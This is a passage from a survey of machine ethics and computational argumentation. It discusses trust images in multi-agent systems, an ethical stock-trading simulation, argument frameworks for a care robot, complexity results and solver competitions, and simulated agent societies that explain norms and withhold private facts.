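The 2016 paper does not specify how Robin learns what Little John believes. Robin could challenge the gift under a dialogue protocol, and Little John could justify it by saying that Peter is poor. Observation alone may not reveal an agent's principles. In the 2018 report, Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral, while Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. An observer who never saw either of them with a chance to rob a rich man could not tell their rules apart.

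### From judgments to trust

A single judgment is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. Boissier and colleagues therefore combine repeated judgments into an *image*, which is the share of an agent's observed actions that the judge considers right:

image = total weight of the right actions ÷ total weight of all observed actions.

The judge then converts this number into a label. In the project's demonstration, an image below 0.4 is "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "congruent". Boissier and colleagues call these limits arbitrary. When the label reaches the judge's threshold for trust, the judge adds the belief that it trusts the other agent.

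The weights can change the result. If an agent acts wrongly five times and then rightly five times, equal weights give it an image of 5/10 = 0.5, which is neutral. If the last five actions count double, its image is 10/15, or about 0.67, which is congruent. Boissier and colleagues treat extra weight on recent actions as a form of forgiveness. They also describe a form of tolerance, in which the judge applies a low standard until it has enough observations.

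An agent can judge separately how well another agent follows different sets of moral rules. It might trust a trader to be honest, for example, but not to protect the environment. This trust can affect cooperation because the agent's own rules can mention it. If the value of responsibility requires delegating only to trusted agents, handing a task to an untrusted one fails to support responsibility, and the five-step procedure takes this into account.

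The 2018 report also models how agents form teams when they have different standards for leaving a team. In one example, A and B are together and C is alone, although all three would prefer a single team. A moves only to an existing team that it prefers and that will accept it, and it does not want to leave B to join C. B would rather be alone than with A, but leaves only with A's consent, which A refuses. C is content as long as it is no worse off than it would be alone. The arrangement is therefore stable by each agent's own standard. Knowing each other's standards would not help unless the agents could also propose a joint move.

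### The asset-management demonstration

The project tested its ideas on a simulated stock market. In the first simulation, which Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier describe in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, there were three types of agent:

- ten agents per asset that placed random orders to create activity;
- eight "zero-ethics" agents that followed a simple trading strategy;
- two ethical agents that used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, then applied the judgment process.

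The strategy was to buy a share when its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its 40-minute average, and to sell otherwise. When the price moved unusually far from the average, the strategy was to do the opposite. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

The ethical agents believed that the energy company EDF produced nuclear power and that Legrand, an electrical equipment maker, had an environmental label. Their value supports counted trading nuclear shares as good for fighting climate change but bad for promoting renewable energy, so trading EDF was both moral and immoral. They had three principles, in this order:

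1. A trade is right if it is possible, moral, not immoral and desirable.
2. A trade is right if it is possible, not immoral and desirable.
3. A trade is right if it is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

Cointe and colleagues recorded Legrand's price and trading volume and the contents of one ethical agent's portfolio. The agent never traded EDF, because all three principles exclude immoral trades. It traded Legrand most often, and turned to other shares when no moral trade was available. These results follow from the rules, so the simulation mainly tests whether the software applies them correctly. Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much profit the agents lost by following their ethics.

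The EDF result also shows how literally such agents follow their rules. An investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell any nuclear shares, but this agent kept any EDF shares it started with because selling them also counted as trading.

*Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) describes a later simulation in which agents judged each other in a market with six assets. It reports results for three groups of ethical agents with different theories of the good. One agent tracked its ethical image of the others over time. Agents that had the same ethics had similar images, and most of the rest slowly converged to values that reflected their behaviour. The published results do not show whether trust led to better cooperation.

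Some random traders had images of exactly 0 or 1 throughout because they could trade only one asset, so the judge considered all their trades right or all of them wrong. A program that placed random orders for an approved share could therefore get a perfect image without any ethics, and it would be "congruent" at the thresholds above. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model's judgments are based on behaviour and not intentions.

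### Turning the parts into arguments

The traders calculated verdicts but did not argue about them. An earlier report from the same project, *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), proposes an argumentation framework with a type of argument for each part of an agent's reasoning.

| Type | Subject | Example from a patient-monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Facts | The patient is endangering his health |
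| Instrumental | Plans | Telling the physician would inform her of the danger |
| Explanatory | Desires | The agent wants the physician to know |
| Normative | Norms | If the patient is in danger, the agent must tell the physician |
| Moral | Values promoted or betrayed | Promising secrecy and then telling the physician betrays honesty |
| Value | Which values matter now | Privacy matters if the patient is not endangering his health |

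Arguments can support as well as attack each other. For example, the agent's desire supports the plan to tell the physician, while the moral argument about honesty attacks the combination of promising secrecy and telling her. The rules allow only facts to attack facts, and they bar norms from attacking desires because the law should not dictate what an agent wants.

Bench-Capon's frameworks rank privacy among an agent's values. Here, the importance of privacy depends on an argument whose premise can be attacked. Evidence that the patient is endangering his health attacks that premise, so privacy stops counting without any change to a general ranking of values.

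The framework still needs preferences to decide which attacks succeed. An agent ranks the types of argument, so a pleasure-seeking agent might put desires first and a virtuous one might put values first. Supporters from higher-ranked types add more strength to an argument and attackers reduce it, so a favoured argument can lose if enough others oppose it. However, the definition has a gap because it counts one argument as preferred to another if the first is stronger at any step of a repeated calculation. Two arguments can each be stronger at different steps, so each would be preferred to the other and neither could defeat the other.

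### A principle learned from ethicists

Researchers can also start with an agent that already makes decisions and translate its principle into arguments. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) does this for a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot scores each action on seven duties, from 2 (satisfies the duty a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot). It then compares actions using a principle that a program learned from ethicists' judgments about pairs of actions.

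In the paper's example, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The robot is fully charged. Four of its six possible actions satisfy at least one duty, and all four score 0 on the three duties the table omits.

| Action | Stay ready for tasks | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
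| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned principle has ten clauses, and each sets a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores meet all the minimums in at least one clause. Warning the patient scores 2 higher on harm than looking for another task, 2 lower on doing good and 1 lower on autonomy. The seventh clause requires an advantage of at least 1 on harm and allows a loss of up to 2 on doing good. It sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so warning is preferable. If looking for another task had scored 2 on doing good, the loss would have been 3 and neither action would have been preferable under any clause.

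Warning and notifying are equally good at minimising harm, so the seventh clause cannot separate them. Another clause favours warning, which violates autonomy less.

To express this in assumption-based argumentation, the paper treats "the consequences of this action are acceptable" as an assumption. Each of the four actions has an argument that relies on its own assumption. Six further arguments use a clause and the consequences of one action to show that another action's consequences are unacceptable. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and arguments from the consequences of warning successfully attack the arguments for the other three actions. All the standard rules of acceptance therefore give the same extension, and the robot warns the patient.

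The paper proves that an action is one of the robot's choices exactly when at least one extension contains the argument for it. The translation is therefore faithful, and it also adds an explanation. If someone asks why the robot isn't charging its battery, the robot can cite the consequences of warning and the seventh clause. It cannot yet explain why the clause is right, because the arguments do not refer to the cases the ethicists judged.

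Under the seventh clause, a one-point advantage on harm outweighs any loss of autonomy, provided the limits on the other duties hold. Many patients would dispute that, and anyone who reads the clause can object to it. Objecting would be much harder if the robot had learned the same preference without stating it.

### A conflict between autonomy and beneficence

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) consider a similar patient but assign the numbers to facts instead of duties. Their care robot treats two principles, respecting autonomy and acting beneficently, as assumptions. The patient refuses medication, and going without it is risky. Beneficence and the risk support giving the medicine, while autonomy and the refusal support not giving it. Each action leads to an attack on the principle that supports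 the other action, so there are two stable extensions, one for each choice.

The weights are meant to help a person choose. Baldi and colleagues set the risk at 7 out of 10 and the strength of the refusal at 9. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, and principles have no weight of their own. The robot can also keep both principles by ignoring the attacks between them, with a penalty equal to the heaviest attack it ignores. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with a risk of 9.5.

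| Quantity | How to calculate it | Risk = 7 | Risk = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for giving the medicine | Risk | 7 | 9.5 |
| Support for not giving it | Refusal | 9 | 9 |
| Attack on autonomy | Lower of risk and refusal | 7 | 9 |
| Attack on beneficence | Lower of risk and refusal | 7 | 9 |
| Cost of keeping both principles | Higher of the two attacks | 7 | 9 |
| Slight recommendation | Action with more support | Don't give | Give |

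If the robot keeps both principles, it has no workable plan, because it would have to both give and withhold the medicine. The cost only indicates how serious the conflict is. The two attacks always have equal weight in this example, so the recommendation comes from comparing 7 with 9.

That comparison is fragile. Elsewhere in the paper, Baldi and colleagues mention a risk of 95% for a patient with the same severity of illness and reduction in mental capacity. This is 9.5 on their scale, which reverses the recommendation. The patient's reduced mental capacity also counts only towards the risk, though a doctor might give her refusal less weight because of it.

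Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid ranking the principles in advance, and they leave the final decision to a person. But comparing the two numbers assumes that a point of risk matters as much as a point of reluctance, which is already a judgment about beneficence and autonomy. The choice of options also matters, since this robot can only give or withhold the medicine, while the eldercare robot could warn its patient.

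### Are explicit principles worth the cost?

Cointe and colleagues compare explicit ethics with two common alternatives. Designers can work out acceptable behaviour for every situation in advance, or a program can learn from experts' judgments. They argue that both alternatives make it hard for agents with different ethics to cooperate, because neither agent can examine the other's ethics. The contrast with explicit ethics is less sharp for the value-driven agent, which learns from experts but produces a principle that people can read.

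The examples above illustrate three advantages of explicit principles. People can inspect them, such as the clause that puts harm before autonomy. Other agents can use them to predict behaviour, as Robin could by running Little John's calculation before Little John acts. And because the parts are separate, an objector can challenge one belief, value support or principle without rejecting the rest.

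One drawback is that somebody has to write all this down, just as stakeholders must write norms for the Jiminy advisor. Baldi and colleagues note that it is far from obvious how to derive precise rules from general principles, and the agent that could not sell its nuclear shares shows how a small choice of wording can have odd results. Learning from ethicists reduces the work, but the value-driven agent learns only from cases on which they agree, so it has the least guidance on issues that are most likely to divide the public.

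Agents also need a shared vocabulary. Cointe and colleagues assume that all agents use the same list of values and moral labels. Even with a shared list, two agents could both promise to protect the environment while one counts nuclear power as a benefit to it and the other as a harm. They would need to exchange their value supports as well as the names of their values.

The most serious problem is that an agent may not follow the principles it states. When an agent's program selects actions by applying its principles, as in the stock market example, anyone with access to the program can check that it does so. An agent that belongs to someone else might publish one set of principles and follow another, and then even a fully informed judgment of that agent would rest on false information. Images based on observed actions provide some protection, but Boissier and colleagues point out that a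 judge cannot tell whether an apparently unethical action came from different principles, different values or a different view of the facts.

The observations also have to be informative. A trader that claims to avoid nuclear shares gives little evidence of its principles by not buying them while their price is falling. Its behaviour while the price is rising would be a much better test, because keeping to the principle would then cost it money. The project's images count both cases equally unless the judge weights them differently.

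## How large the problems are and how large they could be

People can work through the insulin and smart home cases on paper. With hundreds of arguments they would need a computer, and the running time depends on the size of the graph and which question they ask.

### Worst-case costs

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, usually in the worst case. The choice of method can matter far more than the speed of the machine. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, give the example of sorting 100 numbers. A program that tries every possible order could run for longer than the age of the universe, even at a trillion steps a second. One that repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers needs about 10,000 steps, which takes less than two minutes at 100 steps a second.

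Four classes of yes-or-no question cover most of what agents need to ask about arguments.

- *P*: a program can always find the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- *NP*: whenever the answer is yes, there is a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take much longer.
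- *coNP*: the same holds whenever the answer is no.
- *Π₂ᴾ*: whenever the answer is no, there is a counterexample, but checking the counterexample may itself be as hard as a question in NP or coNP.

A question is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others. No known method answers NP-complete questions quickly in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

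Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, give the classes for most of the questions below.

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is an argument in the grounded extension? | P | Each round of the calculation adds at least one argument or ends it |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete | The evidence is an admissible set that contains it |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | The counterexample is a preferred extension without it |
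| Is it acceptable under one given value ordering? | P | The steps grow in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks |
| Is it acceptable under some value ordering? | NP-complete | The evidence is the ordering |
| Is it acceptable under every value ordering? | coNP-complete | The counterexample is an ordering under which it fails |

The third question is harder than the second because its counterexample is harder to check. A program can quickly confirm that a set is admissible, but to confirm that it is a preferred extension, the program must also rule out every larger admissible set that contains it.

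The questions about value orderings are hard only when there are many values. The full insulin case has four values and therefore 24 orderings without ties. Ten values have about 3.6 million orderings, which a computer could check in six minutes at 10,000 a second. Twenty values would take the same computer more than seven million years.

Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof shows why no fast method is likely to work in every case. They start from an NP-complete puzzle, which asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. For each variable, they create two values and a ring of four arguments, each attacking the next, with the two values alternating around the ring. Ranking one value higher makes one pair of arguments acceptable, which represents setting the variable to true. Ranking the other higher represents false. Each clause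 becomes an argument that attacks a final argument, and the acceptable arguments in the rings attack the clauses they satisfy. The final argument is acceptable under some ordering exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for checking whether such an ordering exists would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

This construction needs two values for each variable and one more for the clauses, so a puzzle with 100 variables becomes a debate with 201 values. That is far more than any ethical example has.

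Dunne and Bench-Capon also consider whether an argument depends on ranking one particular value above another, which two agents with different values might want to know. An argument depends on that ranking if it is acceptable under some ordering that puts the first value higher and under no ordering that puts the second higher. Checking the first condition is an NP problem and checking the second is a coNP problem, and they prove that the combined problem is complete for DP, the class of such combinations. Finding the exact preference that separates two agents can therefore be harder than checking whether any ordering supports one agent's argument.

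### How rules multiply arguments

These results apply to a graph that has already been built. Dvořák and Dunne separate evaluating a graph from the earlier step of building arguments and finding the conflicts between them. That earlier step can create a very large graph from a short list of rules.

Suppose a hospital's rules lead from an observation to a duty in 20 steps, with two alternative rules for each step, or 40 rules in all. An argument for the duty uses one rule at each step, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, arguments for the same duty. Rules with several premises multiply the number further. If a rule has two premises and each has ten arguments for it, the rule yields 100 arguments.

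A program can avoid much of this by working directly with assumptions, as in assumption-based argumentation. The main questions about extensions then fall into the same complexity classes as they do for Dung's frameworks, even though the program starts from rules instead of a finished graph.

### What solvers can handle

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) gives some evidence of how often hard cases occur, which worst-case results do not show. Every two years since 2015, it has run argumentation programs, called solvers, on a shared set of test cases. In 2023, all the solvers that gave exact answers about Dung's frameworks translated the question into a logical formula and passed it to a satisfiability solver, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to make a formula true.

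*ICCMA 2023* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, 2025) reports the results of the fifth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) describes the next one, and *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) gives its final results, announced in February 2026.

| | 2023 competition | 2025 competition |
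|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 329 | 322 |
| Arguments in each | 100 to 2,500,000, with a mean of 29,791 | At least 100 |
| Time limit for each question | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Best solver, "in some preferred extension?" | 312 solved (95%) | At least 311 solved (97%) |
| Best solver, "in every preferred extension?" | 299 solved (91%) | At least 305 solved (95%) |

The figures for solved cases in 2025 are lower bounds, because ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives average scores for these solvers instead of counts. A solver's score on a case is its running time, or 2,400 seconds if it fails. The best average for the first question was about 88 seconds, so that solver failed on at most 11 of the 322 cases.

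The same scoring implies that in 2023 the best solver, when it succeeded, took about 21 seconds on average to answer the first question and 26 seconds to answer the second. These times are impressive for graphs of this size but too slow for deciding whether a car should brake.

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, and the pattern of attacks can matter more than their number. In 2023, at least one solver answered both questions for every graph in a family that included some with tens of thousands of arguments. On some harder tasks, which used other definitions of an extension, every solver failed on certain graphs with only 301 to 1,489 arguments.

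A program called harper++ also did well with a very simple method. To decide whether an argument was in every preferred extension, it checked only whether the argument was in the grounded extension, which is easy to compute. It was right in 300 of the 303 cases whose answer was known. However, the correct answer was "no" in 271 of those cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 89% of the time.

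Agents in a dialogue face a graph that changes as they speak. The 2023 competition tested solvers on changing graphs, using sequences of 64 rounds with 16 questions in each round and 32 changes to the graph between rounds. Solvers had 20 minutes for each sequence. For the question about some preferred extension, the winner's average score implies that it completed at least 78% of the sequences.

A separate part of the 2023 competition used 400 randomly generated sets of rules in assumption-based argumentation, each containing between 25 and 5,000 statements. The winner, ASPforABA, does not build individual arguments. It solved at least 376 of them on each of six tasks, including every set with 500 statements or fewer. The runner-up, which first translates the rules into a graph, solved at most 227 on any task.

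Another solver, Crustabri, also turned the rules into a graph, and its results suggest that having many alternative rules for a claim was a problem. On one task, it solved 99 of 100 cases in which each claim had up to five rules with up to ten premises each, but only 11 of 100 in which each claim had up to ten rules with up to five premises each. ASPforABA solved all 200. The comparison is imperfect because Crustabri gave a few wrong answers and the organisers disqualified it, but those errors can't explain such a large difference.

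None of these test cases are ethical disputes. The graphs in the main track come from random generators, traffic networks, planning problems, databases and constructions meant to be hard for solvers. Both competitions left out graphs with fewer than 100 arguments, which would exclude every ethical example in the earlier sections. In 2025, one of the three families of rule-based cases was inspired by a real application, and Apostolakis and colleagues describe it as computationally simple for the competition's tasks. Another family was hard by design. In 2023, Järvisalo and colleagues had received only one submission of new test material, a generator of random graphs, and then asked for more cases from real uses of argumentation.

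The competitions do not test questions about value orderings either. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* shows how to translate the question about some value ordering into a logical formula, so the same satisfiability solvers could work on it.

### How researchers test machine ethics

In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues published the first systematic review of machine ethics. It covered 49 papers on implementations and classified them by ethical theory and technical design.

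*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) looks at selected systems from the same period. Nallur found that researchers often tested systems on ethical dilemmas and counted them as successful if they resolved the dilemma in a particular way. One program advised nurses on what to do when a patient refused treatment, using rules it had derived from training cases. Its developers never tried it with nurses in a hospital. Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and put it in physical situations where its goals conflicted with those laws. The robot predicted the results of its planned actions and changed its plans when they would break a law. But Nallur warns that a small error in the code that scored those results could have reversed the robot's priorities.

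Later research has often used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched for papers published before January 2024 and narrowed 605 results to 62, though one caption gives the number as 48. They list 28 papers with an empirical contribution and sort the test settings into five groups, with one paper appearing in two groups.

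| Test setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources fairly among several agents | 7 |
| Abstract worlds with forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Moving through an environment where goals or values conflict | 10 |
| More sophisticated simulations, of a smart electricity grid and a financial market | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

The first group shows that at least seven papers involved several agents. The total is probably higher, because Vishwanath and colleagues also saw multi-agent learning elsewhere in the literature but did not count it separately.

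Many of the settings are games. In one, an agent has to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. In another, a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, eating the ghosts is unethical. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely used each other's settings, so they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics rather than with another ethical design. They also doubted whether some tests concerned ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learns what its owner likes to eat.

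These agents learn from rewards and do not argue, so the counts don't directly measure argumentation. But they show that small invented tests are common across machine ethics, including in research where nobody has to write out arguments by hand.

### Computing the answer or obtaining the inputs

The ethical cases in the literature are far smaller than the ones solvers compete on.

| Case | Number of arguments |
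|---|---|
| Dunne and Bench-Capon's short version of the insulin case | 4 |
| Smart home | 5 |
| Smart speaker | 6, plus 4 that state facts |
| Eldercare robot and medication | 10 |
| Secret cigarette | 12 |
| Full insulin case | 13 |
| Smallest graphs in the 2023 competition | 100 |
| Average graph in the 2023 competition | 29,791 |

Brute force could solve the ethical cases. The full insulin case has thirteen arguments, which form 8,192 subsets, so testing every subset under each of the 24 value orderings would take fewer than 200,000 checks.

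Ethical cases also seem able to grow much larger. The random rule sets with 2,000 statements contained roughly 4,000 to 10,000 rules each, judging by the generator's settings, and ASPforABA failed on them only three times across all six tasks. The smart speaker had six norms. Real norms may produce harder patterns than random rules do, but an ethical case could grow several hundred times larger before reaching the sizes at which this solver regularly failed.

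Obtaining the norms, facts and attacks currently seems to be the bigger limit. Nallur points out that designers of rule-based systems must decide in advance which rules to include, as stakeholders must for the Jiminy advisor. Another system he describes can apply several ethical theories, but people must write its models of cause and effect, and the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change.

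The work of specifying conflicts also grows quickly with the number of arguments. Thirteen arguments form 156 ordered pairs in which one might attack the other, and 1,000 arguments form 999,000. At ten seconds per pair, one person would need about 69 working weeks of 40 hours to check all 999,000. Software that builds arguments from rules can find many attacks automatically, but people still have to specify which conclusions are incompatible and which exceptions apply.

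A mistake in one attack can matter more than any shortage of computing power. Dunne and Bench-Capon's short version of the insulin case has these arguments.

| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life | Life | None |
| B | Hal may take it, because he will otherwise die, while the threat to Carla is only potential | Life | A and D |
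| C | Hal must not take it, because it is Carla's property | Property | B |
| D | Hal must replace it once the emergency is over | Property | C |

B is acceptable under both orderings, for the same reasons as in Bench-Capon's smaller version. Dunne and Bench-Capon have B attack A because they think an actual threat to life overrides a potential one. Someone who considered the danger to Carla just as real might have A attack B instead. Nothing would then attack A, and because A and B promote the same value, A would defeat B under both orderings. Reversing one arrow changes Hal's justification from objectively acceptable to indefensible. A solver could evaluate either graph almost instantly, but it cannot determine which one describes the case correctly.

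The competitions measured computing time directly on hundreds of cases, though not on ethical ones. The evidence that inputs are hard to obtain is mostly indirect. Researchers may choose small examples because readers can check them, rather than because larger inputs are hard to obtain. None of these studies measured how long it takes to collect the norms of a real hospital or family, or how often two people would agree on which arguments attack which.

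Computing could become the tighter limit in some applications. If language models extracted arguments from documents in bulk, graphs might become so large that no solver can handle some patterns of attack. A device that must act within a fraction of a second has much less time than the competitions allow, and may have to use the grounded extension even when that extension contains no advice.

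## Simulated societies of agents that give reasons

Ethical cases have stayed small partly because people had to write the norms by hand. In several simulated societies, agents instead learn rules from rewards and penalties, then offer those rules to one another as reasons, which makes larger populations possible. The insulin simulations had two or three agents, and Karunatillake and colleagues' negotiation experiment had 30. The largest society described below has 200.

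Programmers still choose the payoffs, the values and the list of facts that a rule can mention. A simulation can therefore show the effects of a way of giving reasons under those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions match any real office or library. Checking this requires studies with people, such as those of PACCART, a system that argues about its users' privacy.

### Citing norms to avoid a penalty

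*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether a phone should ring. Suppose Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent has norms in favour of ringing for urgent calls and for family, and a norm against ringing in meetings. The agent lets the phone ring if the two norms in favour together have a higher expected reward than the norm against.

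If Alice's agent gives no explanation, her colleague Bob's agent sees only a broken norm about meetings and penalises her. If Alice's agent cites the norms it acted on, other agents check them against their own. Charlie's agent shares the norm about urgent calls but has none about family calls. If it values the urgent-call norm above silence in meetings, it would have rung too, so it imposes no penalty. Otherwise it rejects the explanation and penalises Alice, and her agent revises how much it values its norms.

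The agents start without any norms. They learn them with XCS, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm.

1. The agent finds all its rules whose conditions hold in the present situation. If they support too few actions, it adds random ones.
2. For each action, it adds up the rewards predicted by the rules that recommend it, giving more weight to rules with accurate records. It usually takes the action with the highest total, but sometimes tries a random one.
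3. After receiving a reward *r*, it changes the prediction *p* of each rule behind the action to *p* + 0.1(*r* − *p*). A rule that predicted 0.5 and earned 1 now predicts 0.55.
4. It breeds new rules by mixing and altering the conditions of successful ones. It also merges a specific rule into a more general one if the general rule predicts better.

An explanation consists of the rules that recommended the chosen action.

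Agrawal and colleagues compared agents with fixed norms, agents that learned norms but never explained their actions, and agents that learned norms and explained their actions. They also varied whose payoffs the agents counted. Selfish agents counted only their own, considerate agents only other people's, and pragmatic agents everyone's equally. The mixed society was half pragmatic, a quarter selfish and a quarter considerate. They ran each simulation eight times, for 10,000 steps each time. The table gives the share of actions that the affected agents regarded as complying with norms, followed by the average payoff.

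| Society | Fixed norms | Learning only | Learning and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 27%; 0.68 | 56%; 1.21 | 89%; 1.94 |
| Selfish | 27%; 0.68 | 49%; 1.10 | 68%; 1.55 |
| Considerate | 27%; 0.69 | 70%; 0.97 | 77%; 1.93 |
| Mixed | 27%; 0.67 | 58%; 1.12 | 78%; 1.76 |

Explaining improved both measures in every society. Selfish agents learned the same norms whether or not they explained themselves, because they ignored other agents' reactions. Their explanations still prevented penalties, because their equally selfish neighbours would have done the same.

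In the pragmatic society, agents that explained themselves settled on the single norm of ringing for every call. Agents that did not explain themselves learned more cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls or when at home. The payoffs explain this difference. Suppose a friend makes a casual call to someone in a library, with one other reader nearby.

| What happens | Person called | Caller | Other reader | Total |
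|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone rings and the reader rejects the explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| The phone stays silent | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The phone rings and the reader accepts the explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Accepting an explanation raises the reader's payoff from −1 to 1, the same as if there had been no noise. Real readers might agree that a call was justified and still find the noise annoying. Much of the benefit of explaining therefore depends on the assumption that accepting a reason removes the annoyance. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they set the payoffs by hand, but they found that their results on average payoff also held with payoffs from an earlier study.

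They also compared their agents with Poros, an earlier system whose agents reveal their whole situation when they break a norm. After 3,000 steps, the affected agents regarded about 74% of actions as compliant under both systems, even though the agents that cited norms withheld about 20% of the facts. This is better evidence for explaining actions by citing norms, because it suggests that observers did not need the withheld facts.

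### Leaving out private facts

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, a framework that lets agents choose which facts to leave out of the reasons they give. In one example, Bella does not wear a mask at the office during a pandemic because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, as Bella does, so Bella can say that the office is safe without mentioning her eczema.

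Exanna agents also learn their rules with XCS. An agent that meets an observer then explains its action as follows.

1. It collects the rules behind the action.
2. It removes every private fact that is unrelated to both its own values and the observer's.
3. It sends the rest to the observer as a rationale.
4. The observer adds the disclosed facts to its beliefs and works out what it would have done, using both the rules it received and its own. It accepts the rationale if the result matches the action it saw.

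The observer then gives positive or negative feedback, which the first agent learns from. The observer cannot challenge the rationale or ask for a missing fact, so the exchange is much simpler than the dialogue at the park gate.

Tzeng and colleagues tested Exanna on 200 agents that moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided in each place whether to wear a mask. At every step, an agent had a 50% chance of interacting with another agent in the same place. Half the agents valued only health, and the rest valued only freedom, which here meant following their own preference about masks. In one comparison society, agents shared all their information, and in another they shared their rules in full. Each simulation ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

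| Measure | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mean payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information retained | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| Deviation from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Tzeng and colleagues describe the rise in acceptance from 0.58 to 0.60 as a large effect. They measure it with Glass's Δ:

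Δ = (Exanna's mean − the other society's mean) ÷ the other society's standard deviation.

By convention, a Δ of 0.8 or more is large, but averages over a whole simulated society vary so little that even a small difference can reach that threshold. When agents shared everything, the standard deviation of the acceptance rate was only 0.02, so a gain of 0.02 gives a Δ of about 1. For the same reason, Agrawal and colleagues could report an effect size of 322 on a similar measure. These effect sizes show that a difference is consistent but do not show that it would matter to anyone. Observers still rejected 40% of the rationales in the Exanna society.

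The paper's table also lists the same two effect sizes, 1.80 and 3.11, for both acceptance and payoff. Effect sizes calculated from the rounded figures are roughly 1 and 2 for acceptance and 1.8 and 4 for payoff, so the acceptance row probably contains the payoff results by mistake. The true effects on acceptance are probably still above 0.8. An appendix table has a clearer error, an effect size of 10.40 for a comparison between two means that are both 0.63.

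The privacy result may follow almost directly from the set-up. Suppose the private facts are the perceived risk of infection, which relates to health, and the agent's preference about masks, which relates to freedom. Two health-minded agents would leave out the preference, two freedom-minded agents would leave out the risk, and a mixed pair would leave out neither. About half of all meetings are between agents of the same type, so agents would withhold half of their private facts in half of their meetings, an average of 0.25.

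The higher payoff is harder to interpret. It came from better feedback, and the agents' payoffs from their own actions did not rise. Freedom-minded agents in the Exanna society at first got worse feedback than those in the other two societies, and then began to act against their own goals more often, with an average deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.06 in the other two. This change also improved the feedback that health-minded agents received. So at least part of the gain came from agents giving way after others rejected their reasons, rather than from finding reasons that others accept. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the freedom-minded agents were right to go without masks.

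Tzeng and colleagues repeated the test five times with less extreme agents, which gave one value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Observers accepted 63% of rationales in the Exanna society, compared with 61% when agents shared everything and 60% when they shared rules. Only the difference between 63% and 60% was statistically significant. The mean payoff was 0.65 in the Exanna society and 0.53 and 0.52 in the other two.

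Agents in that test still retained 25% of their private information. This is odd because they all cared somewhat about both health and freedom, so the filter as described should have kept facts related to either. The program may use only each agent's main value.

All these results assume that agents can recognise each other's values on sight. Without that knowledge, Bella's agent could not tell whether Alice would want to hear about risk or about preferences. The model also has no penalty for losing privacy, so an agent has no reason to protect a medical fact more carefully than a trivial one. Tzeng and colleagues say that future versions should include such a penalty.

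### When privacy decides the dispute

*Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) gives each disclosure a cost and lets both sides reply. In its example, Belle and Cadence both want a priority seat on public transport. They agree that the older person has the better claim, unless the other has a more serious health condition, but neither knows the other's age or health. Cadence asks for the seat. Belle replies that she may be older and reveals that she is 60. If Cadence is older, she can reveal her age. She can also keep her age private and reveal a health condition instead.

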